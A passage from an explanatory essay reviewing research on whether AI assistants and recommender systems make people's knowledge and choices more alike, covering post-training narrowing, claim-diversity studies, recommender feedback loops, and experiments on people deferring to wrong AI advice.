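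A test on poverty and homelessness gave similar results. After post-training, models mentioned job retraining and a universal basic income much more often, and pension reform and changes to landlordship much less often. The drop in odds for landlordship would take a topic from half of the base models' answers to about 4 per cent of answers after post-training.

Post-training is meant to do some of this narrowing, because base models produce more nonsense, and a topic isn't worth mentioning merely because a base model mentioned it. The prompts also asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution, which invites a single answer. We can't tell from the study how much of the change came from ratings, because post-training also includes practice on example conversations. Still, landlords plainly matter to homelessness, and a reader who gets an answer about job retraining can't tell that the model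 no longer mentions landlords.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to restore variety. In the planting example, it would take a temperature of about 4 to bring 97 and 3 per cent back to 70 and 30. The setting applies to every word, so the sentences would become incoherent long before it got that high. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which changing the temperature failed to restore variety, although the models in that research had been trained on AI-written text. Peter and colleagues had some success with asking a model to brainstorm before answering. They had more with a model specially trained on climate questions, which stayed closest to the base models' mixture but still mentioned alternative economic systems less often than they did.

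### Well-ranked pages and defensible advice

Retrieval can turn up a page that the model barely learned from, but only if the search engine ranks that page highly. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) uses a typical setup, which takes the top 20 Google results on a topic, picks out the paragraphs closest in meaning to the question, and passes up to 1,000 tokens of them (roughly 750 words) to the model. This setup would miss a village's practice described on a page that ranks two hundredth. In a language with little text online, state media will be prominent among the pages that retrieval can find, as they are in the training text.

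Consensus answers are sometimes a deliberate policy, as with the farming chatbot's reliance on recognised sources. According to Dennison, its operators prefer research-backed advice because it is easier to defend, not because they assume it is always right. Dennison's account rests on a conversation with one senior leader, but the incentive is easy to see. The farmer can blame the operator if the chatbot passes on a local practice and a crop fails, but never finds out if it withholds a practice that would have worked. When official advice fails, as it did in Bali and Cumbria, the operator can at least say it followed the ministry's advice.

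An operator in this position would leave out some local practices even if it had perfect data and believed they worked better on average. A better language model wouldn't change that, but cheap ways to test the practices might. So might a rule protecting operators who clearly labelled a practice as untested, though farmers would then bear more of the risk.

### How varied the answers are

Wright and colleagues tried to measure epistemic diversity directly by counting the different claims a model makes on a topic. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, 125 of which concerned people and events from 12 countries. For each topic they used 200 differently worded requests, such as "write me an essay about democracy". Each model answered each request once from memory and once with retrieval, producing about 1.7 million responses. Another model then split the responses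 into 70 million separate claims, and a program put two claims in the same group if each implied the other.

They could have simply counted the groups, but then a claim that a model made once would count as much as one that it made a thousand times. They used Hill-Shannon diversity instead, a measure that ecologists apply to species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. The result is an effective number of claims. If a model makes K different claims equally often, D equals K, and if it makes one claim over and over, D is 1. The three dishes at temperature 1 have a diversity of about 2.5, because pizza is so much more common than biryani. At temperature 0.5 the figure falls to 1.8.

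Sample size can distort this, because a larger sample turns up more rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of a model's full range of claims each sample covered, mainly from the number of claims that occurred only once, and cut the samples down until they all covered the same proportion. For comparison, they put the top 40 Google results for each topic through the same steps, but trimmed them only when their coverage was above the common level. Their coverage was usually well below it, so the comparison probably understates how varied the search results were.

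| Source of claims | Average diversity |
|---|---|
| Typical model, from memory | 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 search results | 3,110 |

The search results were about 19 per cent more varied than the best model's answers and more than three times as varied as a typical model's answers from memory. But the 40 web pages may each have a different author, and hardly anyone reads all 40 pages. A person who reads one page may well meet fewer claims than someone who reads a chatbot's answer. The gap is therefore evidence about the range of claims people meet collectively. If a whole population moved from search to an assistant, that range would probably narrow, though each person might meet as many claims as before.

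Not all of the extra variety is useful, since a false claim adds as much to the score as a true one. Some of it may also be a measurement error, because the grouping program failed to match about 14 per cent of the leftover claims that belonged in an existing group. It probably failed more often when the wording differed more, which would have exaggerated the diversity of pages by many different writers.

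In every family of models in the study except Qwen, newer versions tended to make more varied claims than older ones, with the biggest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the idea that assistants are steadily becoming more uniform. But part of the increase may come from more detailed answers, because an essay full of dates and figures contains more distinct claims than a vague one, even if both take the same view. The newest model studied dates from August 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

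Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, with averages of about 1,130 for small models, 910 for medium ones and 724 for large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so reuse the same material whenever a topic comes up. Peter and colleagues also found less variety in larger finished models. But GPT-5, the most varied of all, is unlikely to be small, although OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models. Size may matter less than what the developer does with the model afterwards.

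Retrieval raised diversity overall, with the largest gains on topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Models gained more from retrieval when the search results for a country's topics were more varied (the correlation was 0.73 across 13 groups of topics). All the searches ran from the United States, which may explain part of the pattern. An operator who wants answers to include more local accounts could start by changing where the assistant searches.

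Wright and colleagues also asked whose account of a country the models were giving. For eight countries, they compared the models' claims with those in the English and local-language Wikipedia articles on each topic. The models' answers reflected significantly more of the English article for five countries and significantly more of the local one for none. The requests were all in English, so the result might be different for somebody who asked in Korean. But a foreigner who asks in English is likely to get the English-speaking world's account of a country's history, even where people in the country have published their own.

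### Are all the assistants saying the same thing?

Jiang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended requests from real users. They found that a model tends to repeat itself when given the same request again, and that models from different companies also give similar answers. If so, people can't avoid a consensus answer by switching to another assistant. This doesn't contradict the rising scores that Wright and colleagues found, because they measured each model's variety separately. Each model could make more claims every year while all the models made the same ones.

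The two studies seem to disagree about whether single models are getting more varied, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measured variety. Jiang and colleagues turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. When Wright and colleagues applied this method to the responses they had collected, most of the improvement in variety over time disappeared, as did the effects of model size and retrieval. Web search still came out as more varied than the models.

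They think this method is too coarse for questions of fact, and their example is persuasive. Two contradictory sentences, one calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and the other adding a "not", scored 0.94 for similarity, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. By this measure, an assistant that reported both sides of a dispute might seem to repeat itself. For a poem or a slogan, though, general likeness is close to what a reader would notice and find dull. Counting claims seems better for the questions people once asked elders and neighbours, where a single word can change the advice.

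### Topics too small to test

None of these measurements deals directly with village or family knowledge. Wright and colleagues chose only topics whose English Wikipedia article was rated C or better for quality, which rules out poor and very short articles, and they acknowledge that this excludes niche subjects. All eleven of their Indian topics are political leaders, rulers or events in national history. One is the Partition of 1947. A family that crossed the new border that year may have its own account, which is probably not in the English article or any other. Peter and colleagues chose climate change and poverty, about which much has been published.

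*M-GATE* comes no closer to covering household knowledge. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard and an institution that sets the rules, and they admit that this favours languages with official support. They left out Kurdish, for example, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. They also mention MultiLoKo, an earlier test from 2025 that covers local knowledge in 31 languages. It comes closer, but a test in 31 languages needs answers its makers can look up or confirm, and much of what a household knows would not meet that condition.

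The results can't simply be extended to smaller topics, either. Diversity scores can rise every year while answers still include no undocumented knowledge. In the food example, a dish that no source has mentioned has almost no chance of coming up, even at a high temperature and with carefully handled ratings. Since English accounts outweigh local ones even for famous events, the gap is probably worse for village matters, but that is a guess. For very local questions, the web may hold no confident majority answer, and an assistant might then give general advice, invent something, or ask the user for details.

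A fairer test would start with local practices that somebody has recorded and checked, such as the planting clusters of the Balinese temples. Researchers could ask assistants for advice as a farmer would, first without naming the place and then naming it. If the answer moved toward the local practice, the assistant already had the knowledge, and the first question failed because it left out the place. If the answer stayed the same, the cause would be the training text, the ratings or the operator's policy.

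## Do recommender systems make people's choices more alike?

Similar answers from AI assistants will make people more alike only if people act on them. Researchers have studied a version of this problem since the 2000s in recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, songs or products a website shows each person.

The studies measure different things, which explains some of their disagreements. Individual diversity is the range of things one person chooses, and collective diversity is the range across a whole population. Suppose ten people each play one song all week, and all ten songs are different. If a recommender then gets everyone to play the same three songs, each person's range triples while the group's falls from ten songs to three. Similarity between people is different from both kinds of diversity. If everyone watched every film on a website once, no film would dominate,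 but all the viewing histories would be identical.

### How a recommender learns from its own suggestions

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past choices resemble a user's and suggests whatever is most popular among them. The company then retrains the program on newer records of people's choices. Some of those choices were made because the program suggested them, so its earlier suggestions shape its later ones.

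Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a model with two products to show what can happen. Call them film A and film B. Left alone, each viewer would pick A with a probability of 70 per cent. The recommender suggests whichever film has more viewings so far, or tosses a coin if they are level. Half of the time the viewer takes the suggestion, whatever it is. The chance that the next viewer watches A is therefore

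0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × g,

where g is 1 if A leads, 0 if B leads and ½ if they are level. The first viewer watches A with a probability of 60 per cent. Once A leads, the probability rises to 85 per cent, so the lead tends to grow. If B gets ahead instead, A's chance falls to 35 per cent and B's lead tends to grow.

In the long run, A's share of viewings settles at either 85 or 35 per cent. Fleder and Hosanagar calculated that it settles at the higher figure about 73 per cent of the time. In the other 27 per cent of cases, B ends up with 65 per cent of the viewings, although most viewers would have picked A. Anyone who looked only at the company's records in those cases would conclude that people prefer B.

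B can win for good only if viewers follow more than about 29 per cent of suggestions. Below that, A would remain the likelier choice even when B led, and B's lead would eventually disappear. The recommender would then only exaggerate A's popularity. The model also assumes that viewers accept a bad suggestion as readily as a good one, which probably overstates the recommender's influence.

### Early simulations

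Fleder and Hosanagar relaxed that assumption in a simulation that placed 50 consumers and 50 products on a map. Consumers preferred the products nearest to them. Each had heard of many mainstream products in the middle of the map and a few near themselves. A recommendation told consumers about a product and made them more likely to buy it, but they were still unlikely to buy one that was far away.

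The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated sales are. It is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales. It averaged 0.72 in runs without recommendations, in line with estimates for real music and book markets. Ordinary collaborative filtering raised the average to 0.81. A version that gave less weight to popular products raised it only to 0.74, and lowered the coefficient in 17 per cent of runs.

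Consumers heard of more products under both systems. With ordinary collaborative filtering, though, the average number of different products each person bought fell from 1.67 to 1.47. With the version that gave popular products less weight, that average rose to 1.83, while total sales became slightly more concentrated. People discovered new products, but often the same ones as everyone else. Later researchers called this combination of rising individual diversity and falling collective diversity the diversity paradox. In this simulation, both changes were small.

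The result also depends on what the recommender replaces. When Fleder and Hosanagar showed everyone a list of the five best-selling products, the Gini coefficient reached 0.85, higher than with either version of collaborative filtering. A shop that replaced its best-seller list with a recommender would therefore spread its sales more widely, while a shop that added a recommender where it had no list would concentrate them.

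Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, asked whether this growing similarity benefited people. People with similar tastes should make similar choices, so some similarity is a sign that a recommender works. The researchers simulated 100 users and compared their choices with those the same users would have made with an ideal recommender that knew their true tastes. They counted any similarity beyond that baseline as excessive.

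When each recommender was trained only once, users temporarily became slightly too alike. When it was retrained at every step on the choices it had influenced, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they chose. This happened with every system tested except one that made random suggestions. A system that ranked items by overall popularity, and so gave everyone the same list, made users most alike. Content filtering, which matches descriptions of items to a user's tastes, had the smallest effect.

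The users who enjoyed their choices least also tended to have become most like their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes lose out because the system describes everyone with a few general features, which fit those people badly. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation among simulated users.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, give a clearer reason why people with unusual tastes might be worse off. Each of their 1,000 simulated users has a favourite point on a line of genres, usually near the middle. A user's enjoyment of an item is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite. Users can judge quality only roughly, so they treat an item's popularity as a clue to its quality. But items in the middle are popular partly because more users have tastes near them.

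For example, suppose a user's favourite genre is at 6. An item at 6 with a quality of 100 would give an enjoyment of 100, and a mainstream item at 0 with a quality of 103 would give 97. If the mainstream item's popularity makes the user think its quality is 108, they will expect an enjoyment of 102 and choose it, even though they would enjoy the other item more. The preference training example had a similar problem when raters disagreed about planting dates, because the scoring model treated what suited most districts as better.

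Anwar and colleagues found that recommenders based on past choices brought users' average choices much closer together but barely changed the typical range within one person's choices. Mainstream users' range narrowed a little. Users with unusual tastes encountered a wider range, but only because the system pulled them towards what everyone else was consuming. A recommender that suggested the most popular items within each genre widened everyone's range much more, though it still drew people towards average tastes. One that promoted good niche items increased both the range within each person's choices and the differences between people.

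### Does each person's variety last?

More recent simulations start from real records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two more years of shopping. They retrained each recommender every month and varied the share of purchases that came from its suggestions, from none to all.

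Greater reliance on the recommender spread each person's purchases more evenly, lowering the individual Gini coefficient by 11 to 35 per cent. In most cases it also reduced collective diversity, by as much as 28 per cent. But how alike customers' purchases became depended heavily on the algorithm. The overlap between them rose by up to 110 per cent with LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and fell by up to 33 per cent with NeuMF. NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven systems, so the most accurate predictions needn't make people more alike.

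The same group questioned the first half of the diversity paradox in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight recommenders on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of Last.fm, a service that records what people listen to, and tracked the changes month by month. At any fixed level of reliance on the recommender, individual diversity fell steadily over the two years. Heavier reliance gave people more variety at the start but didn't stop the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gains in earlier studies, which compared only the end results, were illusory.

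That conclusion seems too strong, because the reported decline occurred at every level of reliance tested, including zero. Recommendations can't have caused a decline among simulated people who never followed any. A more likely cause is how these people choose for themselves. Four fifths of the options they consider are already popular or ones they have bought before.

The study's measure of individual diversity may add to the decline. It calculates the Gini coefficient only over the things a person has already bought. Someone who bought coffee and socks five times each would score 0, the most diverse possible, while someone who bought coffee 30 times and 20 other things once each would score about 0.55, or much less diverse. As a shopping history grows, regular purchases accumulate and the score tends to rise, even if the person keeps trying new things. Comparing people with and without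 a recommender at the same moment is a better way to isolate its effect. In that comparison, heavier reliance on the recommender usually still left individuals with more diversity by this measure, clearly for music but only mildly for shopping.

With one recommender on the Last.fm data, however, the extra diversity came mostly from listeners dividing their attention more evenly among music they already played, rather than from exploring. How much more alike people's choices became also varied. With three of the recommenders, moving from no reliance to full reliance more than doubled the overlap between Amazon customers' choices. On Last.fm the largest increase was about 15 per cent, probably because the 366 listeners had more than 9,000 artists to choose from and shared few to begin with.

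All of these simulations need assumptions about how people respond to suggestions. In both studies by Barlacchi and colleagues, a simulated person follows the recommender with a fixed probability no matter how poor the suggestions are, whereas people in experiments on real platforms can refuse them.

### What happens on real platforms

Some field evidence matches the diversity paradox. Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) report that Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar ran randomised experiments on an online shop and found that collaborative filtering increased individual diversity but reduced collective diversity.

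Holtz et al. ran a field experiment on Spotify and found close to the reverse, with listeners becoming less alike. They concluded in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* that recommendations can get people to use a service more while narrowing what each person consumes and splitting users into separate groups. This might happen when a recommender matches each person closely and keeps suggesting more of the same. In the simulations that made people most alike, the recommender instead defaulted to whatever was popular overall.

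Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, also found that recommendations went with narrower listening. They analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019 and measured how similar each person's songs were to one another. For the great majority of subscribers, the songs they chose themselves were more varied than the ones Spotify chose for them. Subscribers whose listening became more varied over a year had shifted towards choosing songs themselves.

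This doesn't prove that recommendations narrow people's taste. As Anderson and colleagues point out, people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and explore by themselves at other times. Their category of music that Spotify chose also includes charts and playlists made by human editors. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener. It also found that French radio stations repeated songs more than listeners did when streaming, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

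The largest recent experiment found that better recommendations spread people's choices out. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during that time. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. The least popular titles hardly benefited.

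Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit whenever it can't predict what else a viewer would like. Better methods need less data to identify a good match, so they fall back on hits less often. Moderately popular titles benefit most, because the system already finds the right viewers for hits, and obscure titles have too little data and too few potential fans to gain much.

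An earlier Netflix study points the same way. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a statistical model of the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. They estimated that viewing would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everybody, and by 4 per cent if it went back to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier. Both changes would also make viewing much less diverse. These are predictions, but the model predicted the results of a separate randomised experiment fairly well.

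Both Netflix studies come largely from people who worked at Netflix, which has an interest in the answer. Neither compares the recommender with having none, the comparison in which the early simulations found the greatest harm. They also measure how viewing is spread across titles, so they don't show directly whether viewers became more or less alike.

The platform studies as a whole give little support to the general claim that recommenders make people's choices more alike. The systems most likely to have this effect are those that give many people the same popular suggestions, either by design or because they have too little data about a user to tailor them.

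### From recommenders to assistants

An assistant that gives everyone the consensus answer acts much like the popularity rule that Chaney and colleagues found most homogenizing. For example, it might give the same month to a million people who ask when to plant rice without saying where they live. The assistant may be worse in one respect, because a Netflix subscriber who sees ten hits on the home page can still search the catalogue for something else, whereas someone who gets a single written answer may not find out what it left out.

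But assistants can also personalise in ways that collaborative filters can't. A collaborative filter relies on other people's choices, so it can't recommend something that nobody has bought, and it works badly for a person who resembles nobody else. An assistant can use a farmer's description of a steep, shaded field even if no previous user had one like it. It can also use a practice that appears on a single page, if it retrieves the page or the farmer mentions the practice. This is closer to content filtering, which caused the least excess likeness in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues. The Netflix results suggest a limit, since the improvements did little for titles that few people wanted. An assistant could escape that limit only when it has the relevant details, which people often leave out.

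The feedback loop also differs, because a video service observes what people watch and can retrain on it quickly, while an assistant usually doesn't observe whether the farmer planted in May or how the rice grew. The assistant's advice is therefore less likely to reinforce itself as film B's early lead did, but the assistant also misses evidence that would correct its mistakes. Some feedback returns through users' ratings, and some through text that people write with an assistant's help and that later models learn from. The second route matters mainly for the theory of knowledge collapse.

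The number of separate loops may matter more than their speed. If each of 100 towns in the two-film example had its own recommender that learned only from that town, about 73 towns would end up with film A at 85 per cent and about 27 with A at 35 per cent. Nationally, A's share would be about 71 per cent, almost exactly what people would have chosen on their own. Choices within each town would usually be more concentrated, but the towns would differ, and both films would keep a large audience. With a single recommender, A's share across the whole country would end up at either 85 or 35 per cent.

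Similarly, copying their most successful neighbours worked for the simulated rice farmers in Bali because each block of farms could settle on its own schedule. A few companies supply most of the assistants people use, and Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies give similar answers. The world's assistants may therefore be closer to one national recommender than to 100 local ones, at least when users don't describe their circumstances.

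As with the best-seller list, the effect depends largely on what the assistant replaces. People who used to follow the first result of a web search were already getting much the same advice as everyone else who typed the same words, and an assistant might add variety if it asks about their situation. Someone who used to ask a parent and two neighbours got advice that few people outside the village would have heard, so a whole village that switched to an assistant would lose much more.

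## Do people who use assistants become more alike, or set aside what they know?

Researchers have used two kinds of experiments to test how people respond to an AI's suggestions. Some compare texts that people write with and without AI to see how similar the texts are to one another. Others ask questions with right answers and check whether people abandon what they know when the AI gives bad advice. Most of these experiments are short and use trivia, puzzles or creative writing, so they are only indirect evidence about family and local knowledge such as remedies and planting dates.

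### Describing Diwali with autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers picked 65 people at random to write with an autocomplete tool, while the rest wrote unaided. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and suggested up to ten words in grey whenever the writer paused. Writers could press Tab to accept the words or keep typing.

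The tool's first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. It offered Indian suggestions once a writer had typed enough to reveal the context. Indian participants relied on the tool more than Americans did, taking about 53 per cent of their text from it, compared with 42 per cent for Americans.

The researchers scored how similar the texts were in meaning, as Jiang and colleagues did with models' answers (identical texts score 1). The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's rose from 0.48 without the tool to 0.54 with it. Texts also grew more alike within each country. To see who had moved towards whom, the researchers compared each group's writing with the tool to the other group's unaided writing. Indians' writing shifted 0.22 standard deviations towards unaided American writing, and Americans' writing shifted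 0.12 towards unaided Indian writing. These figures are less certain than the paper's statistical tests imply, because the main test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as separate pieces of evidence when they came from only 118 people and each text appeared in dozens of pairs.

Another test avoids that problem. The researchers trained a simple program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time for unaided texts and 83.5 per cent for texts written with the tool. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 per cent of the time, because 36 of the 65 people with the tool were Indian. The tool had therefore removed most of the clues to the writers' countries from these emails. Requests for leave don't usually mention food, so the change went beyond dropping the names of dishes. Corrected grammar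 doesn't seem to explain it either, because errors fell by about the same amount in both countries.

One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with the tool, mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any festival. An unaided text about chicken biryani named the Malabar style, nutmeg and a dates chutney, while an assisted one praised "rich flavors and spices". Nothing in the assisted texts is false. But the researchers chose these examples, and they come from different people, so the second Diwali writer may have left out cow worship because it isn't part of their own celebration.

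The tool had less effect on what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indians with the tool named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without it. If the tool made no difference, all three would still have been in the group with the tool about one time in five. An Indian public figure was the choice of 44 per cent of those with the tool and 54 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could also easily explain in groups this small. Most participants seem to have kept their own favourites and used the tool to help describe them.

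With the tool, Indians finished each text about 99 seconds faster and Americans about 71 seconds faster, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's abstract reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, but this is true only when each person's writing speed is divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. That figure falls as people accept more suggestions, even if the suggestions help everyone equally. Suppose two people write 0.3 words per second unaided, and each accepted suggestion adds 0.02. The one who accepts three scores 0.12, and the one who accepts six scores 0.07. Indians did edit the suggestions in slightly more of their texts (63.5 per cent against 59.4), which may mean that the suggestions suited them less well, though people who accept more suggestions also have more to edit.

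### Whose idea and whose words

The tool in that experiment interrupted people mid-sentence, so it could affect both what they said and how they said it. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, separated these two effects. They asked 318 native and 326 non-native speakers of English to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a very boring class, each with a short explanation. Some wrote unaided. Others first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, adapt or ignore. A third group thought of their own metaphor, and GPT-4o then offered five ways to explain it.

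Dong and Yakura measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others in its set. Lower numbers mean a more varied set.

| Who supplied what | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Writer supplied everything | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Writer supplied the idea, AI helped explain it | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI offered ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

AI help with the explanations left people's ideas about as varied as before. When AI offered ideas, people's ideas became more alike, and the non-native speakers, who had been the more varied group, lost most of their lead. The test of whether AI had narrowed that lead was inconclusive, so Dong and Yakura's claim that it erased the advantage is too strong. When they measured metaphors and explanations together, both kinds of AI help made the texts more alike, so help with the explanations made people's prose converge even though their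 ideas didn't.

This may explain why some of the Diwali essays were generic. Participants in Dong and Yakura's experiment had finished their metaphors before the AI was involved, but someone writing about biryani with autocomplete could accept a phrase about rich flavours before getting to the nutmeg.

Non-native speakers who used the AI could choose to work in their own language and have the result translated. The 84 who did so produced the most varied metaphors of anyone using AI. They chose the language themselves, though, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

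Writers have a reason to take the AI's ideas anyway. A separate group of 351 people, who didn't know which writers had help, judged the metaphors more apt and better explained when AI had offered ideas. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) had already reported this trade-off in short stories. Individual writers did better with the AI's ideas, but their stories became more alike.

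Writers who saw AI ideas still produced more varied metaphors than the AI did. Dong and Yakura gave three models the age, first language, education and other details of every participant and had the models write in their place. Every simulated set of metaphors was more uniform than every human set. People evidently altered or ignored many of the AI's suggestions.

### How large the effect is

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. They found that AI made creative work more alike, by a small but statistically significant amount that publication bias didn't explain. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow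 a bell curve, a typical piece made with AI would resemble the others more than about 63 per cent of unaided pieces do. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. The questions people take to an elder or a neighbour are mostly about defined problems, so they might show even more convergence. But the 19 studies are about creative work, and convergence on practical questions can be good, as it would be if every family came to agree that azarcon is poisonous.

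de Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and found a small narrowing there too. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because only a few studies covered it and other things changed in the same years.

### When AI ideas add variety

Some experiments have found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), 844 volunteers ranked some example ideas, then thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. The examples either all came from earlier participants or included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, with or without a label. People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas overall, and the ideas were no more or less creative.

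The main difference between the experiments is that Dong and Yakura compared AI ideas with no outside ideas, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared them with other people's ideas. The ideas of people who saw only human ideas became more alike as the experiment went on. ChatGPT's ideas interrupted this convergence because they came from outside the chain. They were also mixed in with human ideas, and participants didn't discuss anything with the AI or let it finish their sentences. Thinking of uses for a tyre is also the kind of open-ended task on which de Rooij and Biskjaer found less convergence.

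In one case described in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied when the AI asked questions about them. When the AI made suggestions, it tended to narrow ideas in an open-ended task but kept them varied when people were inventing products. This difference between tasks is the reverse of the one in the meta-analysis, so it isn't settled which tasks are most at risk.

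The experiment with the tyres resembles a group of neighbours who have all been copying one another and then also start consulting an assistant, which would probably give them new ideas. The experiments in which people otherwise worked alone are a poor model of a village, because villagers already have one another's ideas. Neither design covers people who stop asking their neighbours. New ideas aren't always an advantage. If a Balinese farmer had followed an interesting suggestion and planted in a different month from the neighbours, the pests would have had another field to move to.

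### Giving up a right answer

Experiments can show people abandoning something they know when the questions have right answers, but not when they ask about something like what a boring class feels like, which has no right answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with AI advice that was usually wrong. People who could see the advice almost never declined to answer. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. If they had used the advice only on questions they would otherwise have skipped, they would have gotten at least as many right, so they must have given up some answers that they knew or could have worked out.

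Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In their experiments, 1,372 people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Some of those who accepted it would have got the question wrong anyway, but faulty advice also consistently lowered people's accuracy, so others must have lost answers they could have reached. People who trusted AI more, or who scored lower on reasoning ability or enjoyment of thinking, accepted faulty reasoning more often.

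*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with paid online workers on decisions about tutoring, and found that expertise helped only a little against wrong AI advice. When the AI showed only its verdict and the verdict was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66 per cent of the time, and the online workers about 76 per cent. Participants who saw no AI suggestions made these mistakes significantly less often.

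People defer less when they have a reason to check. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which some people earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42 per cent of the time, while the others rejected it 20 per cent of the time. Money also partly restored people's willingness to withhold an answer in the experiments on saying "I don't know". People evidently keep their own judgement when they defer to advice, since a small payment can lead them to use it again.

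Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from experience which assistants to trust. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, facts and logic, each with two possible answers. They then chatted with an AI assistant about five of the questions, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. For some people it was right in all of the first four chats, and for others it was wrong in all four. The main measure was whether people followed it on the fifth question.

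When participants saw the correct answer after every chat, they followed the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful one 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent. Four bad conversations in a row did not teach people to rely less on the unhelpful assistant unless they were shown the correct answers.

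This may be reasonable. In a trial run, students got 47 per cent of the questions right, slightly worse than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an assistant that might know more, and changing a guess doesn't mean giving up knowledge. In some of the experiments, the fifth question was the one the participant had been least sure about. Assistants arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants started out very confident, which suggests that firmly held knowledge gives some protection, at least when it is correct.

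Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones. People followed the AI's advice 83 per cent of the time and the humans' advice 65 per cent. But the human advisers were other participants typing in a chat box, without the standing of a grandmother who has treated coughs for forty years. The result doesn't show whether a family would believe her or the AI.

All of these experiments gave people far more bad advice than a current assistant would on physics or logic. If an assistant is nearly always right, deferring to it will make most people more accurate, even if they sometimes lose a right answer. But the same habit does more harm on questions where assistants do worse, such as when to plant in one particular valley. People also get less feedback on such questions, since a farmer who plants in May on an assistant's advice never sees the crop that June would have produced.

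### Radiologists who doubted the AI

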